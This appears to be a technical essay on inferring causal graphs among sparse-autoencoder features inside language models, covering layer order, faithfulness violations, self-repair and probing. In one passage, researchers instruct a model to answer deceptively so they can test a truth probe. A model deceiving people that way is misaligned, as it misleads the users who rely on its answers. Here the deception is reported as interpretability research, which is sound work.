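Two features from the same activation vector cannot affect each other within a forward pass, so an arrow between them at most summarizes their correlation.

Tiers allow edges between variables in the same tier, so they do not rule out edges between features of the same activation vector, which cannot cause each other. In the example from Bang and Didelez, the edges between A and B, C and D, and F and G are all within a tier. That makes sense for a health study, in which one wave may cover months of a child's life. If the tiers were activation vectors, all three edges would be impossible, and the researcher would have to look for earlier causes instead. The researcher should therefore forbid edges in either direction between features of the same vector. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) describes a richer format for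 knowledge about groups of variables, which can also record that two groups have no direct connection. In a network without a residual stream, for example, layer 3 would have no direct connection to layer 5.

General-purpose graph learners do not check for this problem. DAGMA, the type of algorithm that Meherab and colleagues adapted for their concept graphs, searches for a directed graph over whatever variables it receives. It can draw arrows between features in the same layer unless the researcher adds restrictions.

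Editing a feature can also make it look as if there is an edge within a layer. Suppose two features are directions of length 1 in the same activation space, with a dot product of 0.3. Adding one unit along either direction raises the reading of the other feature by 0.3. The apparent influence runs both ways because it comes from the angle between the directions, and the network does no computation between the two readings.

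### Concepts that span several layers

Layer order applies to activations, and a concept may correspond to activations in many places. In the GPT-2 graph, Yin and colleagues found a "-self" feature in each layer from 8 to 12. If these were merged into a single "-self" variable, it would have no definite position relative to a feature in layer 10. Merging features can even create a cycle. If a China feature in layer 3 affects a capital feature in layer 8, which affects a China feature in layer 12, then the merged "China" and "capital" variables affect each other.

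Researchers who work with time series avoid this by treating each variable at each time as a separate node, and the same approach works for layers. Whether "China" affects "capital" then becomes a separate question for each pair of layers, and layer order rules out one direction in every pair. However, the graph is larger, and each concept appears in it many times, often as near copies. These copies bring back the problem of several minimal parent sets.

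The order of computation can also differ from the order of causes in the world. Yin and colleagues found a path from a feature about eating food in layer 8 to the "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 9. They say it appears "anti-causal", since people usually get hungry before they eat. But a model may well infer hunger from a mention of food, so the path could still describe the network correctly.

### Direction from the shape of the data

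The ambiguous pair in the previous section had a linear relation and normal noise. Several methods recover the direction of an edge by making different assumptions about the relation or the noise. Layer order already gives the direction for features in different layers, so these methods would be more useful if they could detect hidden common causes or order concepts that span several layers.

The *linear non-Gaussian acyclic model*, or LiNGAM, assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise,

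xᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ + eᵢ,

where the noise terms are independent of one another and none of them is normally distributed. Under these assumptions, as *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) recounts, Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that the distribution determines the whole graph.

A small example shows how the shape of the data can reveal causal direction. Let A and E be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let B = A + E. If we regress B on A, the residual is E, which is independent of A. If we regress A on B, the slope is 1/2 and the residual is (A − E)/2, which is uncorrelated with B but depends on it. When B is close to 2, both A and E must be close to 1, so the residual is close to 0. When B is 0, the residual can be anything from −1 to 1. Only the regression in the true direction leaves an independent residual. If A and E are normal, uncorrelated residuals are also independent, so both regressions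 leave independent residuals and we can't tell the directions apart. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) describes the same limit for independent component analysis, the technique on which the original LiNGAM algorithm relies. It can separate a mixture of independent non-normal sources, but it fails if two of the sources are normal.

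The test also responds to hidden common causes. If A and B each equal a hidden uniform variable H plus their own uniform noise, the residual depends on the predictor in both directions. So LiNGAM could in principle answer the question that layer order leaves open for a single pair of features, without an experiment. This is harder when a direct effect and a hidden cause are both present. *Learning Sparsest Linear Causal DAGs with Latent Confounders via Higher-Order Cumulants* (2026) notes that LiNGAM identifies the complete graph only when there are no hidden variables. With hidden variables, several graphs may fit the same distribution. The paper's method looks for the sparsest one, because the denser ones fit only for special parameter values.

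SAE features easily satisfy LiNGAM's assumption of non-normality, because they are zero most of the time and never negative. Its assumption of independent noise is the problem. Yin and colleagues point out that a language model's activations are deterministic, so the residual of a regression is the error of the linear approximation, and there is no reason to expect it to be independent of the parents. They treat their regression as a summary of dependencies and do not rely on any theorem about identifying causes.

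For example, suppose A is uniform between −1 and 1 and the network computes B = max(0, A), a common operation in neural networks. B equals A/2 + |A|/2, so the best straight line has slope 1/2 and the residual is |A|/2 − 1/4. A completely determines this residual, even though the two are uncorrelated, so the test rejects the true direction. A researcher who took the rejection as a sign of a hidden common cause would be wrong, because A is the only cause of B.

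*Additive-noise models* replace the straight line with a curve:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ) + εᵢ.

*Sparse Additive Model Pruning for Order-Based Causal Structure Learning* (2026) explains that if the functions are smooth and nonlinear and the noise terms are independent, the graph is unique under mild conditions, even when the noise is normal. If B = A³ + ε, for example, the scatter of B around the curve is equally wide for every value of A. The scatter of A for a given B is uneven because the curve is flat near A = 0, so a value of B near 0 leaves A uncertain, while a large value of B determines A closely.

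A flexible curve removes the approximation error in the previous example, but the noise must still be independent of the parents. In a network, the noise εᵢ is the contribution of all the features the researcher left out. Those features come from the same prompt as the parents and will often correlate with them. If the researcher leaves nothing out, there is no noise, and the method cannot determine the edge's direction. For example, when B is exactly A³, A is exactly the cube root of B, so both directions fit perfectly.

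Dominik Janzing and colleagues developed an *information-geometric* method for such deterministic relations. Suppose B = f(A), where f is increasing and both variables run from 0 to 1. The method computes the average logarithm of the slope,

C = ∫ log f′(a) p(a) da,

where p is the density of A. If A is uniform and B = A², C is log 2 − 1, or about −0.31. The same calculation from B to A gives +0.31. The method chooses the direction with the negative value. Its justification is that a cause's distribution should be unrelated to the mechanism that acts on it, so that values of A do not cluster where f happens to be steep.

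Training undermines this justification because it adjusts f using the same data that determine the distribution of A. If the network learns to tell common values apart, f may well become steep where A is most often found. For example, if the density of A is 3a², most values lie near 1, where A² is steepest. C then rises to about +0.36, and the method returns B as the cause of A. Features also usually depend on many inputs. B is then not a function of A alone, and the formula does not apply.

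### The scale of a feature

Another assumption that can determine direction in a linear model is that all noise terms have the same variance σ². If A has no parents and B = bA + noise, then

Var(B) = b²σ² + σ²,

which is larger than Var(A) = σ². Variance increases from cause to effect, so for two variables the one with the smaller variance comes first.

This makes the answer depend on units of measurement. *Tensor-based second-order causal discovery* (Ouyang, Wang and Seigal, 2026) gives two models with the same covariances. In one, x₁ has variance 1, and x₂ = 2x₁ plus noise with variance 1. In the other, x₂ has variance 5, and x₁ = 0.4x₂ plus noise with variance 0.2. The table shows how rescaling x₂ changes the noise variances in both models. All the variance of the variable without a parent counts as noise.

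| Scale of x₂ | Noise variances if x₁ → x₂ | Sum | Noise variances if x₂ → x₁ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 1 | 2 | 5 and 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Divided by 5 | 1 and 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rescaled to variance 1 | 1 and 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 and 0.2 | 1.2 |

Assuming equal noise variances implies x₁ → x₂ on the original scale but x₂ → x₁ after division by 5, although the system has not changed.

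Some graph learners depend on scale without stating such an assumption. The widely used method NOTEARS looks for the acyclic graph with the smallest total squared error, plus a penalty for dense graphs. Apart from the penalty, this amounts to choosing the smaller sum in the table, so the preferred arrow flips when x₂ is divided by 5. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG* (2021), Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed that such methods can do well on artificial benchmarks because of this dependence on scale. In simulated data, variables further down the graph tend to have higher variance, and sorting the variables by variance often recovers the order just as well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore compare their own algorithm with a baseline that sorts by variance and then runs regressions.

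SAE features have no natural scale. Multiplying a feature by 10 and dividing its dictionary vector by 10 leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged. Running NOTEARS on unscaled features could therefore produce arrows that reflect a convention of the SAE's training. Rescaling every feature to variance 1 removes this artefact, but it also removes the information about direction, as the tie in the last row of the table shows.

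Yin and colleagues argue that the criticism does not affect their method, because they take the order from the architecture and use regression only to determine which of the permitted arrows exist. Scale therefore cannot change an arrow's direction, but it can still affect whether the arrow appears. Their type of regression, the lasso, penalises large coefficients, and a predictor on a larger scale is penalised less because it needs a smaller coefficient. To prevent this, they bring all predictors to a common scale before fitting.

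### Choosing prompts

Researchers can choose any prompt, whereas they usually cannot choose the conditions under which an economy operates. A *minimal pair* is two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital city of China is" and "The capital city of Nigeria is". Swapping the country is an intervention on the prompt X, because the researcher sets the word and leaves the rest unchanged. It measures how the prompt affects a feature B, which is P(B | do(X = x)). The effect of another feature A on B is a different quantity, P(B | do(A = a)).

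A standard way to represent such upstream interventions in causal discovery is to add them as variables in an earlier tier. Andrews and colleagues give the example of data on yeast genes from several laboratories, each of which switched off certain genes. They put variables for the laboratory and the experiment in a tier before the genes. The choice of word can likewise be a variable in a tier before the features.

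A minimal pair can show that a word affects a feature. If swapping one word changes a feature in layer 15, the word caused the change, because nothing else differed. A minimal pair can also be evidence against an edge between features. If the swap changes the China feature a lot but leaves the "say a capital" feature the same, the China feature probably has no effect on the "say a capital" feature in that context, unless some other consequence of the swap cancels the effect.

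A researcher can also choose prompts that remove correlations caused by the way people write. For example, they could write equal numbers of prompts that mention a country and ask for a capital, mention a country and ask for something else, ask for a capital without naming a country, and do neither. The two kinds of words are then independent, so their tendency to appear together in ordinary text can't explain a correlation between the country feature and the capital feature. Any remaining correlation must come from the network's processing, but it could arise because one feature affects the other or because both respond to the same word.

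The results are hardest to interpret when a swap changes both features, because the word may affect A, which then affects B, or it may affect each of them separately. Andrews and colleagues discuss a design that resolves this under extra assumptions, the *instrumental variable*. The word must affect A, affect B only through A, and share no hidden cause with B. If the relation is linear and a swap raises A by 2 and B by 1.6, the effect of A on B is 1.6/2 = 0.8 per unit, even if A and B have a hidden common cause. The researcher controls the prompt, so the word shares no hidden cause with B. The assumption that the word affects B only through A is hard to defend in a transformer, because the residual stream gives every word many routes to a later feature.

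Changing a word also changes more than one feature at a time. "China" and "Nigeria" differ in continent, language and how often they appear in text, and any of these may have its own features. Moran and Aragam describe experiments with unknown targets as considerably harder to learn from than those with known targets, especially when the targets are hidden variables. Replacing a word is closer to an experiment with unknown targets, because the researcher knows which word changed but not which features the change affected directly.

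Yin and colleagues say their method uses only observational data, and it learns the graph without overwriting any activation. In their benchmark tests, however, they pool ordinary prompts with the altered versions that rival methods use for patching. The recordings are observational for the features, but they include deliberate contrasts between prompts that a random sample of text might not contain.

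No choice of prompts can replace an intervention on the feature itself. Let W be 1 if the prompt contains a certain word and 0 otherwise. In one network, A = W and B = A. In another, A = W and B = W. Both networks give the same values of A and B on every prompt, so no set of prompts can distinguish them. If a researcher sets A to 0 on a prompt that contains the word, B becomes 0 in the first network and stays at 1 in the second.

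## Does causal faithfulness hold inside a neural network?

A network that computes A = W and B = A has a causal edge from A to B. But both features are constant once W is fixed, so A and B are independent given W. The graph W → A → B does not imply this independence, so causal faithfulness fails. An algorithm that searches for separating sets would delete the edge from A to B.

Faithfulness can also fail when one feature affects another by several routes and the effects cancel. Discovery algorithms usually assume that neither problem occurs. The mathematical defence of this assumption relies on conditions that a trained network may not meet.

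### The case for assuming faithfulness

Suppose A has variance 1 and affects C both directly and through B:

B = aA + noise, C = bA + cB + noise.

The covariance of A and C is b + ac, so with normal noise the two are independent only if b = −ac. The values of a, b and c that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. If we draw the three numbers at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that they satisfy the equation is therefore zero.

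Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved in 1993 that the same is true of every graph with linear relations and normal noise. In 1995, Meek extended the result to variables with finitely many values in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*. His proof relies on the fact that each extra independence holds only where some polynomial in the parameters equals zero. The polynomial cannot be zero everywhere, because d-separation finds every independence that holds for all parameter values, as Dan Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989) explain in *d-Separation*. Its solutions therefore have no volume. A graph has only finitely many possible independences, so the unfaithful parameters together also have no volume, which mathematicians call *measure zero*.

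*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) extends the argument well beyond these two families. It shows that the faithful distributions form an open and dense set among all the distributions a given graph allows. "Open" means that a faithful distribution stays faithful under any small enough change, and "dense" means that an arbitrarily small change can make an unfaithful distribution faithful. The result also covers graphs with hidden variables, so recording only some of a network's features does not by itself invalidate the guarantee.

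These theorems don't establish how close a typical model comes to violating faithfulness. A set can also be small in one sense but not in another. Boeken and colleagues mention a subset of the interval from 0 to 1 that contains no interval and is negligible in the topological sense, yet has a total length of 1/2.

### Near-violations in finite data

A researcher who has a sample rather than exact probabilities cannot distinguish a correlation of 0.001 from zero unless the sample is very large. Meek suggested that the interesting problems in learning from data concern near-violations of faithfulness.

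Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often linear models violate or nearly violate faithfulness. A model is *λ-strong-faithful* if every partial correlation (the correlation between two variables after conditioning on others) that the graph does not force to zero is larger than λ in absolute value. They generated random linear models with weights between −1 and 1, using 10,000 graphs for each setting. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, about 90% of the models failed this condition at λ = 0.01 and about 70% failed it at λ = 0.001.

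More data helps only slowly. A correlation of 0.01 requires about 40,000 independent samples to be two standard errors away from zero, and a correlation of 0.001 requires about 4 million. So in these simulations, a hundredfold increase in data would reduce the share of problematic models only from 90% to 70%.

The percentages overstate the damage to any one graph, because ten variables have up to 11,520 partial correlations and a model fails if just one of them is too small. However, the failure rate dropped only slightly when Uhler and colleagues restricted the check to adjacent variables and to conditioning sets of the size the PC algorithm uses.

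The failure rate depends heavily on the shape of the graph. For ten variables and λ = 0.01, their formulas give a rate of at least 9% for a tree and at least 37% for a single ring. If the first variable affects the last through eight parallel intermediates, the rate is above 99.9%. Excluding weak weights sharply reduced failures for trees but barely helped with parallel routes, because strong effects can also cancel. A transformer has many such routes, since an early feature can affect a late one through any of the features in between.

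### Systems that are not random draws

The measure-zero argument also assumes that nothing favours the special parameter values. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares the argument to choosing a real number at random. The probability of choosing a rational number is zero, but people use rational numbers constantly because they do not choose numbers at random.

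Her main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity varies widely. Salinity affects the slugs' muscle cells in several ways, but two ion pumps together keep the balance of sodium and potassium steady. Salinity outside the cell is therefore statistically independent of ion balance inside it over the range in which the slugs live, even though salinity affects that balance. Slugs with poorly matched pumps would have died, so evolution favoured pumps that made salinity's effects cancel out.

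Similar arguments exist for systems that people control. As Weinberger recounts, Cartwright and Hoover argued that cancellation is likely when a policymaker is trying to produce it. In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (2023), Weinberger examines the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine's speed constant. He argues that such regulation violates faithfulness differently from cancelling paths, that the traditional defences of faithfulness do not apply to these violations, and that we should expect them to be widespread. But he does not consider them a serious obstacle to causal inference, because models at different time scales can still represent the system correctly.

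A feedforward network cannot regulate itself like a governor within one pass, because later activations do not affect earlier ones. Training more closely resembles evolution. It adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error, so it could favour cancellation wherever an early feature's influence makes predictions worse and a later component can subtract it. This undermines the assumption that parameters are random, but it doesn't show that cancellation is common. Most dependences between features are presumably harmless or useful, and removing those would not reduce prediction error.

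Dependence can also disappear without any special weights. *When Dependence Disappears*, an article about nonlinear dynamical systems, gives the example of an ecosystem with two phases, where the effect of predators on prey growth changes sign between phases. If the system spends equal time in each phase, the two variables look nearly independent overall. According to the article, exact cancellation is rare in such systems, but near-cancellation causes the same problem.

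The same could happen in a language model. Suppose a feature for words of praise activates a "positive review" feature in sentences without negation. In negated sentences, the "positive review" feature is active only when praise is absent. If half the prompts contain a negation, and praise is equally common with and without it, the praise feature and the "positive review" feature are independent. Balanced prompt sets, which researchers use to remove correlations caused by how people write, could create this situation. The dependence reappears if the researcher also records which prompts contain a negation and conditions on it.

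### Features that determine one another

Determinism is a more basic problem for neural networks. Suppose a China feature F₁ in layer 3 passes unchanged through layers 4 and 5, giving the chain F₁ → F₂ → F₃ with F₁ = F₂ = F₃. Every pair is perfectly correlated, but conditioning on any one feature makes the other two constant, and therefore independent. The chain implies only one of these three independences, that of F₁ and F₃ given F₂.

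The recovery algorithm that searches every separating set finds one for each pair and deletes all three edges. The PC algorithm, which conditions only on variables that are still adjacent to the pair, behaves differently:

1. It tests F₁ and F₂ given F₃, finds them independent, and deletes the edge between them.
2. It tests F₁ and F₃ given F₂, and deletes that edge too.
3. It reaches F₂ and F₃. Neither has another neighbour left to condition on, so the edge between them survives.

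No testing order recovers both real edges. The last pair tested always keeps its edge, so if that pair is F₁ and F₃, which have no real edge between them, the algorithm returns that false edge and deletes both real ones.

The measure-zero theorems don't apply here. Boeken and colleagues note that the theorem for linear normal models requires every noise variance to be strictly positive, but an exact copy of a feature has no noise. Their extension to other parametric families requires at least one choice of parameters to be faithful. Suppose the network computes F₂ = wF₁ and F₃ = vF₂. For any non-zero w and v, each feature determines the other two, so every such choice is unfaithful. Changing the weights at random does not restore faithfulness, because the network remains deterministic.

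The problem extends beyond copies. In Asiaee's notation, a prompt X determines a first layer H₁, which determines a second layer H₂. Fixing H₁ makes X and H₂ independent, and fixing X makes H₁ and H₂ independent. A faithful graph therefore could not have an edge between H₂ and either X or H₁. But H₂ depends on both, so no graph over these three variables is faithful.

Whether a faithful graph exists over a network's activations depends on whether the recorded features determine one another. No faithful graph exists over complete layers, but some selections of features have one. For example, any two correlated features have a faithful graph, which consists of a single edge. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post on choosing between candidate circuits, is therefore too general when it concludes that no faithful graph exists over network activations.

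### How much variation restores faithfulness

Features in real models are rarely exact copies of one another. Yin and colleagues traced a "-self" feature through several layers of GPT-2 small. The version in layer 11 responded only to "himself", while its parent in layer 10 also responded to other forms.

A small amount of new variation in each layer is enough to recover the correct chain. Let F₁ have variance 1, and let F₂ and F₃ each add independent normal noise with variance 0.01 to the feature before it. All three are still almost perfectly correlated. But the partial correlation is 0.70 between F₁ and F₂ given F₃, 0.71 between F₂ and F₃ given F₁, and 0 between F₁ and F₃ given F₂. The first two are easy to distinguish from 0 even in a small sample.

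But the variation has to be part of the computation. If the three features are exact copies and the noise comes from measuring them imperfectly, every pair has a partial correlation of about 0.50 given the third, so the algorithm draws all three edges, including the false one between F₁ and F₃. SAE features probably contain both kinds of variation, and we can't tell how much of each from the recordings alone.

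Drawing a feature graph from recordings of only a few features leaves common causes hidden. Recording a layer's whole dictionary along with its error term removes many of these hidden causes, but those quantities together determine every later layer exactly. Holding them fixed then leaves no variation for testing whether two later features affect each other.

The choice of prompts can also keep a feature constant. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a common cause whose two effects are independent because it always takes the same value. Similarly, if every prompt asks for a capital city, the capital feature may hardly vary. The recordings would then not show its arrow to "say Beijing", however strong the effect.

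### Independence rules for deterministic systems

One response is to replace d-separation with a rule that takes determinism into account. In *On the Logic of Causal Models*, Dan Geiger and Pearl (1988) introduced an extension called *ID-separation*, which also blocks a path if the conditioning set functionally determines any variable on that path. Geiger, Verma and Pearl developed the idea in 1990 under the name *D-separation*, with a capital D.

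*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (1991) describes a simple way to apply the rule. The method goes through the graph from causes to effects. For each deterministic variable that is not in the conditioning set, it replaces the variable's outgoing arrows with arrows from the variable's parents to its children. It then tests for separation in the new graph.

In the chain of copies, suppose we condition on F₁. F₂ is determined by F₁, so we replace F₂ → F₃ with F₁ → F₃. F₂ and F₃ are now connected only through their common cause F₁, and the rule correctly implies that they are independent given F₁. But it does not imply that F₁ and F₂ are independent given F₃. This independence also holds, because the copying is reversible and F₃ therefore determines both F₁ and F₂. The rule misses it because it only uses the fact that parents determine their children.

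*Factored space models*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2024, handle such cases by using the functions themselves. They describe the world as a combination of factors that can vary independently, and treat every variable as a function of these factors. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap.

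For example, suppose a researcher builds prompts by choosing a country and a type of question independently. The country feature's history contains only the choice of country, the capital feature's history contains only the type of question, and the "say Beijing" feature's history contains both. Conditioning changes the histories. In the chain of copies, fixing F₃ also determines F₁ and F₂, so their histories are empty and do not overlap. Their independence given F₃ therefore follows from the structure and does not violate faithfulness.

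This explains the independences but does not recover the arrows. F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the same function of the prompt, so they have the same history and the model does not order them. It also does not distinguish a network that computes A = W and B = A from one that computes A = W and B = W. The theory requires factors that vary independently, which a researcher can build into prompts but will not find in ordinary text.

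### Effects that cancel

Now suppose each feature has noise of its own, but two effects cancel:

B = 0.8A + u, C = A − 1.25B + e.

Let A, B and C be features in layers 4, 8 and 12, with B = 0.8A + u and C = A − 1.25B + e. Suppose A has variance 1, and u and e are normal variables with variances 0.36 and 0.4375, independent of A and of each other. Then B and C also have variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives C = −1.25u + e, which doesn't contain A, so A and C are independent.

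The recovery algorithm deletes the edge between A and C and records an empty separating set. It keeps the other two edges because A and B have a correlation of 0.8 and B and C have a correlation of −0.45. Since B is not in the separating set, the algorithm treats it as a collider and returns A → B ← C. This graph omits the real arrow between A and C and reverses one of the other two.

No further independence test can reveal the mistake. The only independence in the data is between A and C, and A → B ← C implies that independence and no others, so the distribution is faithful to the wrong graph. Data can reveal some violations of faithfulness, but not this one. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of unfaithfulness and robust causal inference*, argue that common defences of faithfulness do not justify the parts of it that data can test.

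Layer order rules out C → B, and regressing each feature on the earlier ones recovers the correct graph. Regressing B on A gives a coefficient of 0.8, and regressing C on A and B gives coefficients of 1 for A and −1.25 for B. Uhler and colleagues also note that in a model with three variables, faithfulness is no longer an issue once the order is known.

Knowing the order of the features also protects against a less obvious kind of cancellation. Suppose A raises B by 0.25 per unit, and A and B each raise C by 0.5 per unit, with noise variances of 1. All the effects are positive, so no causal paths oppose each other. But conditioning on C, the common effect of A and B, adds a negative dependence between them that exactly offsets the positive one. The recovery algorithm would therefore delete the edge between A and B. A regression of each feature on earlier ones would keep the edge, because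 it would not condition on C when predicting B from A.

Regression can still fail if the cancellation involves a hidden common cause. Let H and u be independent normal variables with variance 1, and let

A = H + u, C = A − 2H + e,

where e is independent noise. The covariance of A and C is 1 − 1 = 0. If nobody records H, regressing C on A gives a coefficient of zero, even with the correct order. But if a researcher raises A by one unit and leaves H alone, C rises by one unit. Here an experiment reveals an arrow that no amount of recorded data on A and C could show.

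### Compensation in language models

Several studies from 2022 to 2024 found language model components that oppose or replace one another. The studies mostly concern attention heads, the units that make up a transformer's attention step.

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output, while two "negative name mover" heads lower its score. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the score difference fell by only about 5%. Eight "backup" heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name.

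The researchers suggested that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer on factual prompts, later layers often compensated for the loss, which is evidence that dropout is not the full explanation. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the model's most likely next word.

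*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the compensation to one of the negative heads. If earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's score. Ablating those components leaves the head with less to suppress, which offsets some of the loss. This mechanism explained 39% of the self-repair on the sentence-completion task.

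In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads in several model families, using text from the whole training distribution rather than one narrow task. Self-repair was widespread but incomplete. It varied greatly between prompts, and later components sometimes overcorrected. Part of the repair came from layer normalization, which rescales activations before the next step. Changes in its scale could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

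The negative heads and the backup heads have different implications for causal faithfulness. A negative head works during ordinary runs, so it can weaken correlations in recorded data, as in the cancellation example. A backup head takes over only after an ablation, so the recordings may show a strong link between a name mover and the answer even though ablating the name movers has little effect. The 5% figure is therefore evidence that an intervention can miss a working component, but not that the component and the output were independent in the undisturbed model.

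These models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the studies examined heads and layers rather than SAE features. The results therefore don't establish how often individual features compensate for each other. A single head may carry many features, and some could have a backup while others do not.

### Interventions need an assumption too

Interventions avoid some failures of faithfulness but not all. In the example where C = A − 1.25B + e, raising A by one unit directly raises C by one unit. It also raises B by 0.8, which lowers C by 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so C does not change. A researcher who changed only A would conclude, as the recovery algorithm did, that A has no effect on C.

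The experiment correctly shows that A has no total effect on C, but it doesn't rule out a direct effect. If the researcher raises A while holding B at its original value, C rises by one unit, which reveals the direct edge from A to C. To do this, the researcher must know about B or hold fixed every feature that might lie on another route.

An experiment that changes one feature at a time needs its own version of faithfulness, which is that changing a cause detectably changes each of its effects. Self-repair violates this assumption when it fully compensates for the change, and makes real effects harder to detect when it partly compensates.

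Ablating components together can reveal a backup, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs in a single layer. Testing pairs would not have been enough for the name movers, because the researchers ablated three heads at once and eight others took over.

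### Testing faithfulness on features

The evidence for these violations varies in strength. Determinism is certain because it follows from how a network computes, and it provably breaks faithfulness when the recorded variables determine one another. Experiments have measured compensation between heads and between layers. SAE features could plausibly cancel closely enough to mislead an independence test, but none of the studies discussed here measured this.

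Yin and colleagues report faithfulness scores for graphs of SAE features, but these scores come from ablations and measure circuit faithfulness, not causal faithfulness.

In most sciences, causal faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows the true graph, and Boeken and colleagues note that it is untestable without any knowledge of that graph. In a neural network, a researcher can get this knowledge by changing one SAE feature while holding the other recorded features fixed, then listing the pairs with a clear direct effect. They could then compute partial correlations for those pairs on prompts run without any intervention. The share of pairs that look independent under at least one conditioning set would show how many real edges an independence-based algorithm might delete.

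## What does a probe show about how a model uses a feature?

A probe that predicts a property from a layer's activations shows that the property is *decodable* there. The model *uses* the property at that layer if changing the part of the activations that the probe reads changes the model's later computation. A probe can decode a property from activations that the model doesn't use. For example, suppose two neurons always have the same value, and the output equals the second neuron. A probe on the first neuron predicts the output perfectly, but changing only the first neuron has no effect on the output.

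### How the distinction developed

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks*, in which a probe must learn arbitrary labels, such as a random label for each word. If a probe does well on a control task, its accuracy on a real task may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) developed *amnesic probing*, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), they found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is to the task. Yonatan Belinkov (2022) reviewed the shortcomings of probing.

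It is hard to remove one piece of information completely without disturbing others. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes cases where removing a probe's direction changed a model's behaviour but did not erase the target information.

### Probe-selected features under intervention

Tiwari and colleagues tested a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features once by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two lists shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 12 of their top 100.

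Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. On statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used for the rankings, the gap between the first two groups was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. When they chose features by combining alignment with how active each feature was, ablation changed 17.6% of the answers. So part of the problem was that the alignment ranking ignored how often and how strongly the features fire.

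*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, ablating features that contributed only to a probe's score never changed the model's top prediction, while ablating features that contributed only to the output always did. Sorting the features by what they contributed to explains some of this contrast. The output group was also about twice as large on average as the probe group.

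A probe can give weight to neurons that carry no information about the property. Let neuron n₁ equal a signal s plus unrelated interference e, and let n₂ equal e alone. The best probe for s is n₁ − n₂, which recovers s exactly. It gives n₂ a weight of −1 only to cancel the interference. The weights that best read a property can therefore differ from the pattern of activity that changes with it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this difference to explain why the best direction for probing may not be the best for *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations to change behaviour.

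The probe's quality also matters. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares the effects of ablating a direction linked to giving up an answer in each of three models. Ablating the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while ablating the one with a score of 0.778 reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Even the lowest-scoring direction predicted the behaviour significantly better than chance. Three models are too few to establish a threshold score.

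An intervention that has no effect does not prove that the model ignores the property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that decoded truth perfectly, but adding small amounts of its direction had no consistent effect. One of the models in that test never answered truthfully to begin with, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in that model's truthfulness. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer with a probe's weights left behaviour unchanged because the effect faded within a few layers, but steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. Ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses, because the model may recover the same information from another token (*Many Are My Names*, 2026).

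Features chosen by observation sometimes have clear effects. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model must choose between two names. Some SAE features fired strongly only when a particular name was the right answer. The score difference between the right and wrong names was about 3.7, and removing one of these features reduced it by about 0.7 on average. Yet the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts after Munigety removed 15 of them together. The most selective features tended to have the smallest effects (a correlation of −0.56, based on only ten features). When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still fired reliably, but removing them had less than half the effect.

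Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features that correspond to a single word. The ablation significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer and SAE they tested. With one family of SAEs, however, the word returned to nearly its old rank at least 96% of the time. Whether a feature seems necessary can therefore depend on which SAE the researcher uses.

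Some studies measure how an intervention affects the probe instead of the model. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, chose SAE features by their probe coefficients and showed that patching them in Llama 3.1 8B shifted the probe's output. They make no claim about the model's output. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the features that ranked highly only for the probe shifted the probe's output the most but changed few of the model's answers.

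### Does the order in which probes succeed give the order of causes?

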